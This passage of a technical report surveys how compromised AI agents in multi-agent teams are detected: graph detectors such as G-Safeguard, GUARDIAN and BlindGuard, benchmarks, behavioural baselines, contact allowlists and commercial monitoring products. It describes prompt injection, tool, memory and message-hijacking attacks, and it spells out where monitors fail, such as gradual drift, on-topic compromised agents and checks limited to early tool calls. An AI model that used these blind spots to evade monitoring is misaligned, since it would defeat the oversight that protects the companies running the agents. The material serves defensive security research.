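The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds, without and then with G-Safeguard, for teams running GPT-4o-mini.

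| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 46% → 28% | 45% → 32% | 49% → 29% | 54% → 29% |
| Prompt injection, general-knowledge exam | 34% → 22% | 30% → 19% | 30% → 20% | 39% → 20% |
| Prompt injection, school maths | 15% → 10% | 17% → 10% | 20% → 10% | 18% → 12% |
| Tool attack | 37% → 3% | 48% → 4% | 40% → 4% | 26% → 3% |
| Memory attack | 18% → 10% | 19% → 9% | 14% → 11% | 15% → 11% |

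The attack success rate is the share of all agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, so it includes ordinary mistakes. On the common-sense questions, it was about 29% in the initial round. With G-Safeguard it stayed near that level, so the detector mostly stopped wrong answers from spreading but didn't correct the agents that started out wrong.

Results were less consistent with other models. When teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, the attack success rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts. In a chain, for example, the rate was 29% with the detector and 21% without.

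G-Safeguard also worked on larger teams than it had trained on. After training on teams of eight agents, it reduced the attack success rate in a team of 65 from 51% to 12%, and in a team of 80 from 23% to 2%. This is useful because generating labelled attacks on a large team is expensive.

### GUARDIAN: rebuilding each round of a debate

A company is unlikely to have many labelled examples of its own agents under attack. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid needing them by extending the autoencoder approach of DOMINANT to conversations with several rounds. GUARDIAN scores agents by how badly a neural network rebuilds the latest round:

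1. It creates a node for each agent in each round, and draws an edge from an agent's answer in one round to every agent that reads it in the next.
2. A graph neural network encodes the graph for each round.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the encodings of successive rounds.
4. As in DOMINANT, two decoders rebuild the agents' text vectors and the edges, here for the latest round, and the errors become the anomaly scores.
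5. The software removes the agent with the highest score, and the network trains further on the remaining agents before it scores the next round.

Training also penalises the encoder for keeping too much detail. The aim is to stop redundant messages from hiding unusual ones.

In one example, four agents disagreed about the answer to a maths problem. GUARDIAN removed a compromised agent after the first round. The other three still disagreed, so it removed an agent that had made up part of its reasoning. The last two agreed on 8, the correct answer.

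Most of the tests used four agents. In some tests the experimenters compromised one agent, in others they corrupted messages between agents, and in the rest they used no attacker and studied how the agents' own made-up claims spread. The reported detection rate is the share of removed agents whose output was anomalous, with earlier rounds counting for more, so it is closer to precision than to the usual detection rate. When the attack targeted an agent, this rate ranged from 72% on biographies of computer scientists to 93% on fact-checking questions. With four agents, choosing at random would find the compromised one in the first round 25% of the time.

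But GUARDIAN didn't have to determine whether anything was wrong. It would remove an agent even from a healthy team if the members hadn't yet agreed on an answer.

The history of the conversation added little to GUARDIAN's accuracy. On maths problems with a compromised agent, teams running GPT-4o were right 45% of the time in an ordinary debate, 72% with GUARDIAN, and 71% with a version of GUARDIAN that used only the current round. DyLAN, which chooses which agents to keep on a team and wasn't designed to detect attackers, reached 70%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from dropping poor contributors, which doesn't require a model of how the team normally communicates.

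### BlindGuard: training on normal runs alone

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, also do without labelled attackers, but they train their detector in advance on normal conversations. Since these contain no bad agents, the researchers make artificial ones by adding noise to the vectors of normal agents:

noisy vector = original vector + α × (length of original vector) × (random direction)

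The vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine similarity between the original and the noisy vector is therefore about 1/√(1 + α²), where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Miao and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives a similarity of about 0.78, so the artificial agent is clearly but not absurdly different from the original.

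This helps explain why the results depended on α. In one test, the AUC was 0.75 with α at 0.8. It fell to 0.52 with α at 0.03, where the noisy vectors were nearly identical to the originals, and to 0.63 with α at 10, where they had almost nothing in common with the originals.

For each agent, BlindGuard joins the vector for the agent's own reply, the average vector for its neighbours and the average vector for the whole team. A small neural network compresses these into one vector. Training pulls the compressed vectors of normal agents together and pushes away those of agents with added noise. BlindGuard adds noise only during training. An agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to the team, so an agent that resembles its teammates gets a low score.

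Suppose five agents answer a question. Four of them have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the fifth, which is compromised. Counting each agent's similarity of 1 to itself, the four normal agents average 0.80 and the compromised one averages 0.44, so it stands out. If two agents are compromised and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the normal agents average 0.68 and the compromised ones 0.56. With three compromised agents, the averages swap, and the two normal agents look anomalous because they are now in the minority.

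### BlindGuard's results

Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard and DOMINANT on teams running GPT-4o-mini. The table gives BlindGuard's AUC for each layout and the range of the other two detectors' AUCs across the four layouts.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random | G-Safeguard | DOMINANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.38–0.47 |
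| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Prompt injection, school maths | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Tool attack | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Memory attack, common sense | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.36–0.40 |

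G-Safeguard did best everywhere, but it had trained on labelled examples of these attacks. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection and tested it on the common-sense memory attack, its AUC fell from about 0.95 to between 0.60 and 0.64. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the same test. G-Safeguard's nearly perfect scores are therefore a poor guide for a company that doesn't know how its agents will be attacked.

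Even at BlindGuard's best AUC, 0.94, about 600 harmless agents would outscore the compromised one in the company with 10,000 agents.

BlindGuard performed best in the star layout, where every other agent communicates with a central one. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the central agent's strong influence, which makes it easy to spot if it is compromised and means that removing it protects nearly all the others.

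### Fewer successful attacks without good detection

A reduction in attack success rate, which papers on these detectors often emphasise, is weak evidence that a detector can find the compromised agents.

In the chain layout with prompt injection on common-sense questions, DOMINANT's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, but removing the agents it flagged still reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 30%. TAM, another general-purpose detector, had an AUC of 0.55 and reduced the rate to 27%. BlindGuard had an AUC of 0.80 and reduced it to 24%. DOMINANT achieved most of BlindGuard's reduction despite being close to guessing, probably because removing any three agents leaves fewer paths for a wrong answer to spread.

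Miao and colleagues describe a star-shaped team in which BlindGuard wrongly flagged the central agent. Cutting that agent off still stopped the attack, because a compromised agent at the edge could reach the others only through the centre.

Removing innocent agents also did little harm in these tests. On common-sense questions with no attack, teams with BlindGuard were right about as often as undefended teams. But every agent was answering the same question, so the team could lose a few answers and still take a majority vote. The example company has only one purchasing agent, and cutting its edges by mistake would stop the purchasing.

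### How much does the graph contribute?

Miao and colleagues ran a simpler detector without the trained network. It applies the same similarity score directly to the vectors of the agents' replies, so it doesn't use the edges.

| Attack on common-sense questions | Detector | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text only | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Prompt injection | BlindGuard | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
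| Memory attack | Text only | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Memory attack | BlindGuard | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

BlindGuard was clearly better than the text-only detector against prompt injection in a chain or a star, but slightly worse in the random layout. Against the memory attack, the two were within 0.05 of each other in every layout. Some of BlindGuard's advantage must come from its training rather than from the edges. Much of the ability to find a compromised agent in these tests therefore comes from comparing what the agents wrote.

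BlindGuard's errors fit the explanation that it measured a difference in style. On a question about the chance that a pupil called Marcus would have to hand in his homework, it missed some compromised agents because they stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It also flagged some innocent agents because they laid out their calculation in an unusual format or made an extra assumption.

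Simple disguises didn't defeat BlindGuard, however. Miao and colleagues gave compromised agents the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84. In another test, one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from the others. BlindGuard still limited the spread. After three rounds in the random layout, the attack success rate was 18%, compared with 31% for an undefended team.

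### What three other designs add

XG-Guard, Pan and colleagues' detector, analyses each agent's text at two levels, so both the overall meaning of a message and its small details can affect the score. It too trains without labelled attackers. In one set of results, its AUC ranged from 0.87 to above 0.99 over six attack scenarios, much closer to G-Safeguard's than BlindGuard's was. One trained model also worked across different layouts and attacks. The improvement came from analysing the text more closely, which again suggests that most of the evidence in these tests is in the text.

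*SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the state of the agents' communication to try to stop an attack before it spreads. It covers attacks on agents as well as *communication hijacking*, in which an attacker intercepts a message between two normal agents and replaces its content. Hijacking is a problem for a detector that assigns blame to agents, because neither agent has been compromised. SAIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 5%, averaged over four attack strategies. Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN against an attack similar to hijacking, and 71% to 95% of its removals were correct by their weighted measure.

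SentinelAgent comes closest to detecting compromised agents from their contacts. At startup, it builds a static graph of permitted contacts from each agent's role and task and each tool's description. While the team works, it checks individual agents, single contacts and whole paths through the graph. A planner that hands out work can usually reach every other agent, but a worker that suddenly contacted everyone would be suspicious. SentinelAgent also keeps a library of known attack paths and uses a language model to help interpret what the agents are doing. According to He and colleagues, it adds newly discovered attacks to the library and adjusts its thresholds as it runs.

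This approach doesn't need a learning period, because the expected graph comes from the configuration. But it relies on accurate descriptions of roles and tools.

### The experimenters chose the contacts

In the tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and BlindGuard, the experimenters decided which agents could talk to each other. A compromised agent had the same channels as an innocent agent in the same position, and it couldn't open new ones. A detector can therefore use the edges to choose which messages to compare and to trace how an error might spread, but an agent's contacts are no evidence of whether it is compromised. The results for XG-Guard and SAIGuard also compare different layouts and many of the same kinds of attack.

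The numbers above measure how well a detector can tell that one agent's answer to a quiz question differs from the others. In the example company, the clearest sign of a hijacked purchasing agent might instead be its first query to the personnel database, and none of these numbers measure how well a detector would notice that.

The tests also fix in advance how many agents the detector flags. In BlindGuard's main experiments, exactly three agents were compromised, and the detector always flagged the three with the highest scores. Every missed attacker therefore came with one false alarm, and a detector that ranked the agents well would not flag too many. In a team of eight with no compromised agents, the same rule would cut the edges of three agents every time, a false positive rate of 37.5%.

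A company wouldn't know the number, so Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold on the score. The attack success rate was 22% for prompt injection in a chain, about the same as with the rule of three. It was 16% for the memory attack in a star, compared with 9% under the rule of three. A threshold can therefore limit the damage, but these rates don't measure how many innocent agents it flags.

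GUARDIAN has a similar limitation, since it removes one agent per round whether or not the team contains an attacker. G-Safeguard can in principle flag nobody, because its classifier gives each agent a separate probability. But it was trained on teams under attack, where compromised agents are far more common than they would be in a company on an ordinary day.

### MAADBench: errors in an escape room

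*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solve puzzles in virtual escape rooms. Each agent has a specialised job, such as choosing the next puzzle, solving a clue, calling a tool or applying the result. The benchmark's software generates each puzzle along with its solution, so it can label every action as correct or anomalous without a human judge.

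The test used 17,180 labelled actions by teams running five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. About 20% of the actions were anomalous. The table gives the AUC of the best detector for each kind of training data and of the detectors built for agent teams.

| Labels available for training | Best detector | Detectors for agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (a small Gemma 4 language model) | |
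| Only normal actions | 0.70 (DOMINANT) | 0.42 (BlindGuard) |
| 5% of the anomalies | 0.80 (DeepSAD) | 0.80 (G-Safeguard) |
| All actions | 0.88 (XGBoost) | 0.83 (G-Safeguard) |

Labels made a large difference. The best detector with full labels outscored the best with no labels by 0.28, compared with about 0.20 in an earlier benchmark of ordinary data tables. An operator who has never caught a rogue agent has no labeled examples of one, and so is limited to the methods in the first two rows of the table.

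BlindGuard did worse than chance, probably because it looks for the agent that differs most from its teammates. That makes sense when they all answer the same question, but in the escape room, the agent that picks puzzles should write different things from the agent that solves them. Most companies' agents also have different jobs, so this result may be more relevant to them than BlindGuard's own tests.

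XGBoost scored highest, although it used no graph. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the previous ones. Its inputs were the length of each call to the language model, the amount of text going in and out, and a vector representing what the agents had written so far. G-Safeguard was also given the graph's edges but scored lower. As in BlindGuard's tests, though, the edges contained little information about misbehaviour, because they recorded the order in which agents acted in a fixed workflow.

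DOMINANT's average AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.45 when Ma and colleagues calculated it within each type of action, so that bad clue solutions were compared with good ones rather than with good tool calls. Some types of action fail much more often than others. For example, 43% of attempts to apply a result were wrong, compared with only 0.5% of final checks. DOMINANT seems to have learned mainly which types of action are error-prone, and was poor at picking out the particular steps that had gone wrong. G-Safeguard did better, averaging 0.67 within action types with 5% of the anomalies labelled.

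Ma and colleagues set each detector's threshold using the true number of anomalies, which an operator wouldn't know. Even with this help, only about 27% of DOMINANT's alerts were correct, compared with 18% for random guessing and 59% for XGBoost.

When one error led to others, the detectors were worst at finding the first one. On average, they caught 29% of first errors and 47% of errors in the middle of a chain. This is a problem for security, since an operator who removes an agent further down the chain leaves the source in place.

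Asking a language model to read the records didn't solve the problem. The largest Gemma model, given three normal and three anomalous examples in its prompt, had an AUC of 0.63. Language models also cost about 100 times as much to run as the conventional detectors.

### CatchBench: is it the structure or the length?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested whether a detector identifies failed runs better when it has information about a run's structure as well as simpler information. Here, an edge is a *dependency*, which links a step to an earlier step whose result it uses. The researchers first trained a model on measures of the run's size, such as the number of steps, and then added features describing the dependencies.

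They used two collections of recordings. SWE-Gym has agents fixing software, and tau-bench has agents using tools to help simulated customers.

| Gain in AUC from dependency features | SWE-Gym | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Size modelled as a straight line | +0.147 | +0.046 |
| Size modelled as a flexible curve | −0.005 | +0.045 |

On SWE-Gym, the large gain from dependency features vanished when the model could fit a nonlinear relationship between run size and failure. Failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter, but the relationship isn't linear, so a linear model captures only part of it. Dependency features improve that model because they are related to size, but they mostly reflect how long the run was. On tau-bench, where size predicts little, a small gain remained.

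The same mistake is easy to make with contact records. A busy agent has more contacts, more distinct partners and more chances to do something unusual. Before crediting a graph detector, an operator could check whether it beats a flexible model that uses only each agent's activity level.

Zhao and colleagues also tested adapted versions of two of the detectors for agent teams on SWE-Gym, and neither had a measurable advantage over a simpler method. G-Safeguard averaged an AUC of 0.824 over several runs, while a linear model with hand-made features averaged 0.819. GUARDIAN scored 0.767, while a general-purpose detector given only simple counts scored 0.765. The original detectors might do better than these adaptations, especially since the version of GUARDIAN didn't rebuild the edges.

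The results of graph autoencoders such as DOMINANT also depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training. DOMINANT's average AUC changed by more than 0.10 when the researchers increased the number of training runs. A company that trained it only once could easily get an unusually good or bad detector without knowing which.

### From errors to hostile agents

Both benchmarks mostly measure whether agents make mistakes, and a compromised agent may not make any. A hijacked purchasing agent could place every order correctly and also send the supplier list to an attacker. A detector trained to find failed tasks would likely miss the leak. Other attacks might be easier to detect than a subtle arithmetic error because they make an agent act far out of character. The AUCs from MAADBench and CatchBench therefore can't be used as estimates of how often detectors would catch attacks.

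The findings about method carry over better from errors to attacks. A detector can score well just by learning the type of step or the length of the run, whether the labels mark errors or attacks. BlindGuard's assumption that teammates should sound alike is wrong for a team of specialists, whatever the cause of the anomaly.

GAMMAF, a benchmarking framework that Pablo Mateo-Torrejón and Alfonso Sánchez-Macián published in 2026, is closer to the security problem because it plants hostile agents in the team, so its labels mark which agents are malicious rather than which made errors. However, a detector trained on planted attackers may learn to recognise how the experimenters planted them.

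Zhao and colleagues found an example of this in their own data. One of their tasks was to read an agent's configuration and identify the tools the agent didn't need. In one of the six sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list. A rule that flagged every tool except the first found all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms, even though it used no information about what the tools did.

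Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier step a later one depended on. The change left an inconsistency in the graph, and a simple check for it found every fault. They decided not to treat results on those faults as evidence of how well detectors work.

G-Safeguard's drop from about 0.95 to about 0.60 on an unfamiliar attack may have a similar cause. Its training attackers all followed the experimenters' templates, so it could succeed by learning them. Testing it on attacks written by different people would help show how much of its accuracy remains.

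A direct test of contact-based detection would need a team of specialists with real tools, in which a hijacked agent could choose whom to contact. Most runs would have to be free of attacks, and the experimenters would have to set the alert threshold before seeing the results. They could then compare a graph neural network with a plain list of each agent's past contacts, and count the false alarms from both.

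## Do AI agents behave regularly enough to have a baseline?

AI agents behave fairly regularly when they repeat a clearly specified task, and less so when the request is vague. A baseline is therefore more useful for an agent with a narrow job, such as the purchasing agent, than for an assistant that takes on whatever people ask. Agents also change in ways that employees don't. A company can replace an agent's model overnight, or create an agent that exists for only 30 seconds.

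### Are agents just another kind of insider?

Some security practitioners treat an agent as one more account to profile. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a blog post for the software company Splunk, calls agents "a new entity type, not a new paradigm". Like employees, agents hold credentials and decide for themselves how to do their work. A security team can therefore follow the routine it already uses for insiders: find a source of records, learn what is normal, choose features and test the detector. Sharad thinks getting good records of what agents do is more pressing than modelling them.

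The argument against a baseline is that AI agents may lack the habits that make it possible to profile people. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive at Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring, points out that most employees work predictable hours and use the same applications. But an agent may have good reason to work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and choose its own steps to reach a result. Its permissions may also grow as the company using it gives it more to do.

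The two positions are closer than they seem. The Exabeam executive still wants baselines, but wants them to compare an agent with its own past and purpose instead of with human habits. Sharad also warns that judging agents by human standards could cause many false positives. Neither offers evidence that an agent's past behavior is regular enough to be a useful baseline, and both work for companies that would like to sell the monitoring.

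Security teams disagree about how well they can establish baselines. Abnormal AI, another security company, published a survey of security professionals on 5 November 2026. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents' activity. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at it.

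Other answers are hard to reconcile. While 76% of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for people's sign-ins, roughly half said they did so for AI agents, with similar figures for other automated accounts. Yet about 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. The respondents were rating their own organisations, so the survey measures confidence better than ability. Abnormal AI also benefits if companies worry about this, because it had launched a product called AI Agent Security a month earlier, as Lagonsin reports in *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (2026).

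### How much do repeated runs differ?

The most direct measurements come from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which gave six language models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always gave the same answer to the same request, so any differences between runs came from the model.

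*Tool sequence similarity* compares the order of the tool calls in two runs:

Similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one call. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another run skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

*Argument consistency* compares the details the agent fills in, such as the date of the event. It is the number of details two calls share, divided by the number of distinct details across both. If two calls have the same date, time and length for a meeting but different titles, they share three of five distinct details, so their score is 0.6.

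On average, tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69.

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

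This is regular enough to learn from, but too irregular for a detector to flag every departure. If ten runs contain 1.6 distinct sequences on average, then an average of at least 0.6 runs in ten differ from the most common sequence. A detector that flagged every such run would have a false positive rate of at least 6% with GPT-4.1 and 23% with Llama 3.3. In the company with 10,000 agents, a rate of just 1% made 99 of every 100 alerts false. A detector could raise fewer false alarms by accepting every sequence it had seen before, or by ignoring the order of the calls, since an agent that uses the same tools in a different order has the same contacts.

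A log of tool names doesn't always show whom an agent contacted, though. In these tests, agents sent all their email through one tool and filled in the recipient as an argument, so the log would look the same whether an agent wrote to a colleague or to a stranger. An operator would have to extract the recipient from the arguments, where agents are less consistent. Yagubyan found that much of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, so standardising the format should remove some of it.

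Vague requests made agents less predictable. For requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", tool sequence similarity averaged 0.79 and argument consistency 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 for the other tasks.

Yagubyan suggests a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls of each run with a reference, because 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in those calls. This would be a poor security check. Most of the tasks took only a few calls, so differences had little room to appear later. A prompt injection also takes effect only after the agent has read the hostile text. If the purchasing agent read a doctored catalogue entry on its second call, it would misbehave on its third, which the monitor doesn't check.

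Variation was also associated with mistakes. Models got 90% of runs right on tasks where their runs had a similarity of at least 0.90, compared with 61% on tasks where their runs were less similar. Harder tasks may produce both more variation and more errors, so this doesn't show that the run that differs from the others is the one that fails.

The tests probably understate how much agents vary at work, where tools return different answers from day to day and people seldom make the same request twice. The models tested are also well behind current ones, which could be more or less consistent. Yagubyan cites an earlier study by Mehta, Ramesh and Singla, in which agents that answered questions by searching produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences in ten runs. Both studies used benchmark tasks, so neither measured how an agent's contacts vary over months at a real company.

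### What makes an agent easier to profile?

**A narrow role** keeps an agent's tasks similar, so nearly all of its activity involves a few contacts. The Exabeam executive gives the example of a finance agent that normally uses accounting systems but might pose a different level of risk if it started using human resources software. A general assistant might have good reasons to use both. A company could split the assistant into several specialised agents, but it would then also have to monitor the messages between them.

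Profiling also depends on **complete logs**. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' records that would make gaps visible. Each record has a number and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's previous record. If someone deletes record 500, the numbering skips from 499 to 501, and the fingerprint in record 501 doesn't match record 499. Each record also carries a digital signature, so nobody without the key can insert a fake one. The format can't reveal actions that the logging software never recorded.

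Detailed logs can create a privacy problem because they may contain customers' names, payments and documents. Sharif recommends replacing identifying details with codes wherever an analyst only needs to know that two records concern the same person. A detector could still track which customers an agent normally writes to without storing their names.

An agent's declared tools give the operator a standard to apply before the agent has any history. Developers can use Praxen, an open-source program from Exabeam, to check before deployment whether an agent's behaviour matches its declared remit. Finding a mismatch then is useful because a detector that started learning after deployment might treat the behaviour outside the remit as normal.

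### What makes a baseline go wrong?

A new task can add contacts that aren't in the baseline, as when the manager asked the purchasing agent to check on last year's approvers. Recording the task along with the contacts makes it possible to estimate how likely each contact is for that task. Pogorelec explains that an analyst may need to know what the agent was asked to do and whose permissions it used. The description of the task should come from whoever assigned it, since a hijacked agent could make one up.

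#### Updates and drift

A new model or a rewritten prompt can change an agent's behavior in a day. In Yagubyan's tests, Llama 3.3 produced about twice as many distinct tool sequences as GPT-4.1, so a company that switched from GPT-4.1 to Llama might get many more false alarms if it kept the same alert threshold. The tests compared each model only with itself, so they don't measure how much the usual sequence would change after a switch.

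Sharif's remedy is to require a signed record of every update and raise an alert when behaviour shifts suddenly without one. Exabeam offers a similar alert for an agent whose model version doesn't match the approved one, according to its *Seeing the Invisible*. But a signed record shows only that the company approved the update, which could still have made the agent worse. The detector also needs a new baseline after an update. The company could get one by running the new version on a sample of recent tasks before release, ideally with simulated tools so that the agent doesn't place the same orders twice.

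Gradual drift is harder to detect because each day looks much like the day before. Sharif proposes keeping one baseline for the past 24 hours and another for the past 90 days, and raising an alert if they diverge. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with 40 catalogue queries a day and the number grows by 1% a day. After 90 days, it sends 98 queries a day, which is only 1% more than the day before but 52% more than its average over the previous 90 days. If the number grew by 0.1% a day, the gap would be only about 5%, which is well within the agent's ordinary variation. The comparison also can't show why the queries increased, since a growing business would produce the same increase as an attacker slowly copying the catalogue.

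A 90-day baseline adjusts slowly to legitimate changes as well. If an update leads an agent to send a tenth of its messages to a new tax service, that service will account for only 1% of the 90-day record after nine days. The company could restart the record after each update, but it would lose the older data it needs to detect slow drift.

#### Agents that exist for minutes

A company may create an agent for a single job and delete it afterward. One security chief quoted by Pogorelec gave the example of AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not be able to tell which agent produced it, especially if the agent was running several layers deep inside another process.

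A short-lived agent has no past to compare it with, so its baseline has to come from all the agents in the same role. If a company creates 400 invoice agents a day and each sends five messages, the baseline can draw on 2,000 messages a day. This version of the peer-group method uses no individual history, and it still misses a fault that all the agents share.

The company also needs to record which agent created which. In Sharif's format, a parent agent signs a record for each child it creates, and the child is not allowed wider permissions than the parent. The format is less convenient for peer groups because it requires a signed list of every member, which a company would have to update constantly for agents that last half a minute. It would be easier to assign the peer group to the template the company uses to create the agents.

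The agent will probably be gone by the time anyone reads an alert, but the alert can still lead an analyst to the parent agent, which may be creating more agents.

#### Agents that choose their own tools

Some agents look for new tools or websites as they work, so new contacts are normal for them. Under the Pitman–Yor model described earlier, the surprise of a new contact is 6.3 bits for the invoice agent but only 3.3 bits for the research agent, which often makes new contacts. So the research agent's baseline, though accurate, isn't much help in finding an intruder.

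One remedy is to learn which categories of contact an agent makes. A research agent would not look unusual if it visited another news site, but it would if it queried an internal database for the first time. This method can miss an attacker's website if the site falls into the same category as the news sites.

#### Several agents with one credential

If the purchasing agent and the ledger agent log in with the same account, the records show a single account that sometimes queries the personnel database. A detector could not tell that the purchasing agent had made this month's query. Sharing an account also broadens the baseline, which then covers everything that either agent normally does.

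The remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Google's Agent Identity product does this, according to SecurityBrief, and Sharif's format ties each agent's records to a registered signing key. A separate identity shows which agent's credentials were used, but not who was in control, because someone who steals an agent's key can act under its name. Sharif relies on the baseline to detect that.

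### When is a list of permitted contacts enough?

An operator can list the parties an agent may contact and have software block all others, instead of learning the agent's normal contacts. SecurityBrief describes a Google product, Agent Gateway, that applies policies to connections between agents and from agents to tools.

| Situation | Learned baseline | Enforced list |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's first day | Has to rely on its peers' records | Works immediately |
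| A contact outside the agent's role | Raises an alert, usually after the contact | Blocks the contact |
| A permitted contact at an odd time, in an odd volume or on an odd topic | May raise an alert | Allows it, unless the list sets limits |
| A legitimate new contact | Raises a false alarm | Stops the work until someone edits the list |
| Maintenance | Reviewing alerts and relearning after updates | Editing the list as roles change |

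The work of maintaining a list depends on how often the agent needs a new contact. The invoice agent used three contacts in its first 200 messages, so its list would have needed three entries. The research agent used 40, so someone would have had to approve a new contact every five messages on average. People who approve that many requests may stop reading them carefully.

Lists of permitted contacts therefore take the least work for the agents that are easiest to profile, and neither method works well for an agent whose contacts keep changing. The company can instead write a short list of what that agent may not reach, such as the personnel database and the payment system, and leave the rest open.

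A list of permitted contacts makes learning a baseline unnecessary if none of those contacts could do serious harm, whatever their timing, volume or content. The purchasing agent's list doesn't quite meet this standard. It includes only the catalogue, the manager and the ledger agent, but the purchasing agent could ask the ledger agent for salary data. The company could prevent this by forbidding the ledger agent to pass on anything from the personnel database. The ledger agent still needs the database for payroll, so the company might also limit it to one query in the last three days of the month. Enough rules like these would leave little for a baseline to detect, but a baseline can still detect odd patterns that nobody thought to write a rule against.

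A company could combine the two methods by drafting the list from past contacts and having a person review it. The review matters because the records may include contacts that the agent should never have had and may omit some that it will need at the end of the year. Guerra and colleagues tested an allowlist built from past records without review, and most of its alerts were false.

Running a draft list against old records would show how much legitimate work the list would have blocked. Google is developing a related feature for its monitoring product that will let customers write rules for their business and check them against past traffic (Pogorelec, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, 2026).

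### What was available in 2026?

Companies can already buy behaviour monitoring designed for AI agents, but its accuracy is hard to judge. Google's product overview, Exabeam's launch announcement and Sharif's proposed format all describe what a detector should look for, but none gives a detection rate or false positive rate.

**Google's Agent Anomaly Detection** was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply to use it. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for unusual sessions. A deeper analysis then examines the flagged sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of the result. Pogorelec says Google uses a language model for this analysis. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their details.

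For example, a user might ask an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent might call the same tool repeatedly until it had retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call would cause an error or clearly break a rule, but the pattern would be unusual. The language model could then assess whether the user had a good reason to want the catalogue.

This design saves money because the expensive language model processes only a small part of the traffic. But it never processes sessions that the statistical models classify as ordinary, so the product cannot detect anything those models miss. The analysis also runs separately from the agent's work, which avoids slowing the agent down, but a harmful action may be complete before anyone receives a warning.

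The product covers only agents that a company builds with Google's development kit and runs on Google's platform. The agents' logs must be stored in the United States and include their prompts and responses. Other agents don't appear in the product's list, so a company can't use it as a complete inventory. Google also sells a more conventional detector for known signs of attack, such as connections to malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

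**Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics** extends the company's UEBA software from people to agents. Chelmo (2026), in *What's New in New-Scale April 2026*, says it models, among other things, an agent's tool use, web activity, outbound communication and volume of requests. Chelmo's examples include an agent that normally writes summaries but starts making many calls to outside services, and a development agent that opens code repositories it has not used before. These are deviations in volume and in contacts, so the product is close to this report's method for interaction graphs.

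A later release doubled the number of AI-related detections to 90, according to ChannelDrive's *Exabeam Updates Behavior Intelligence to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*. These detections are patterns that the software looks for, so adding more could catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms.

Sharif's format, AEBA, is meant to let products from different companies share agents' records and baselines. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. The first version dates from April 2026 and was set to expire on 17 October.

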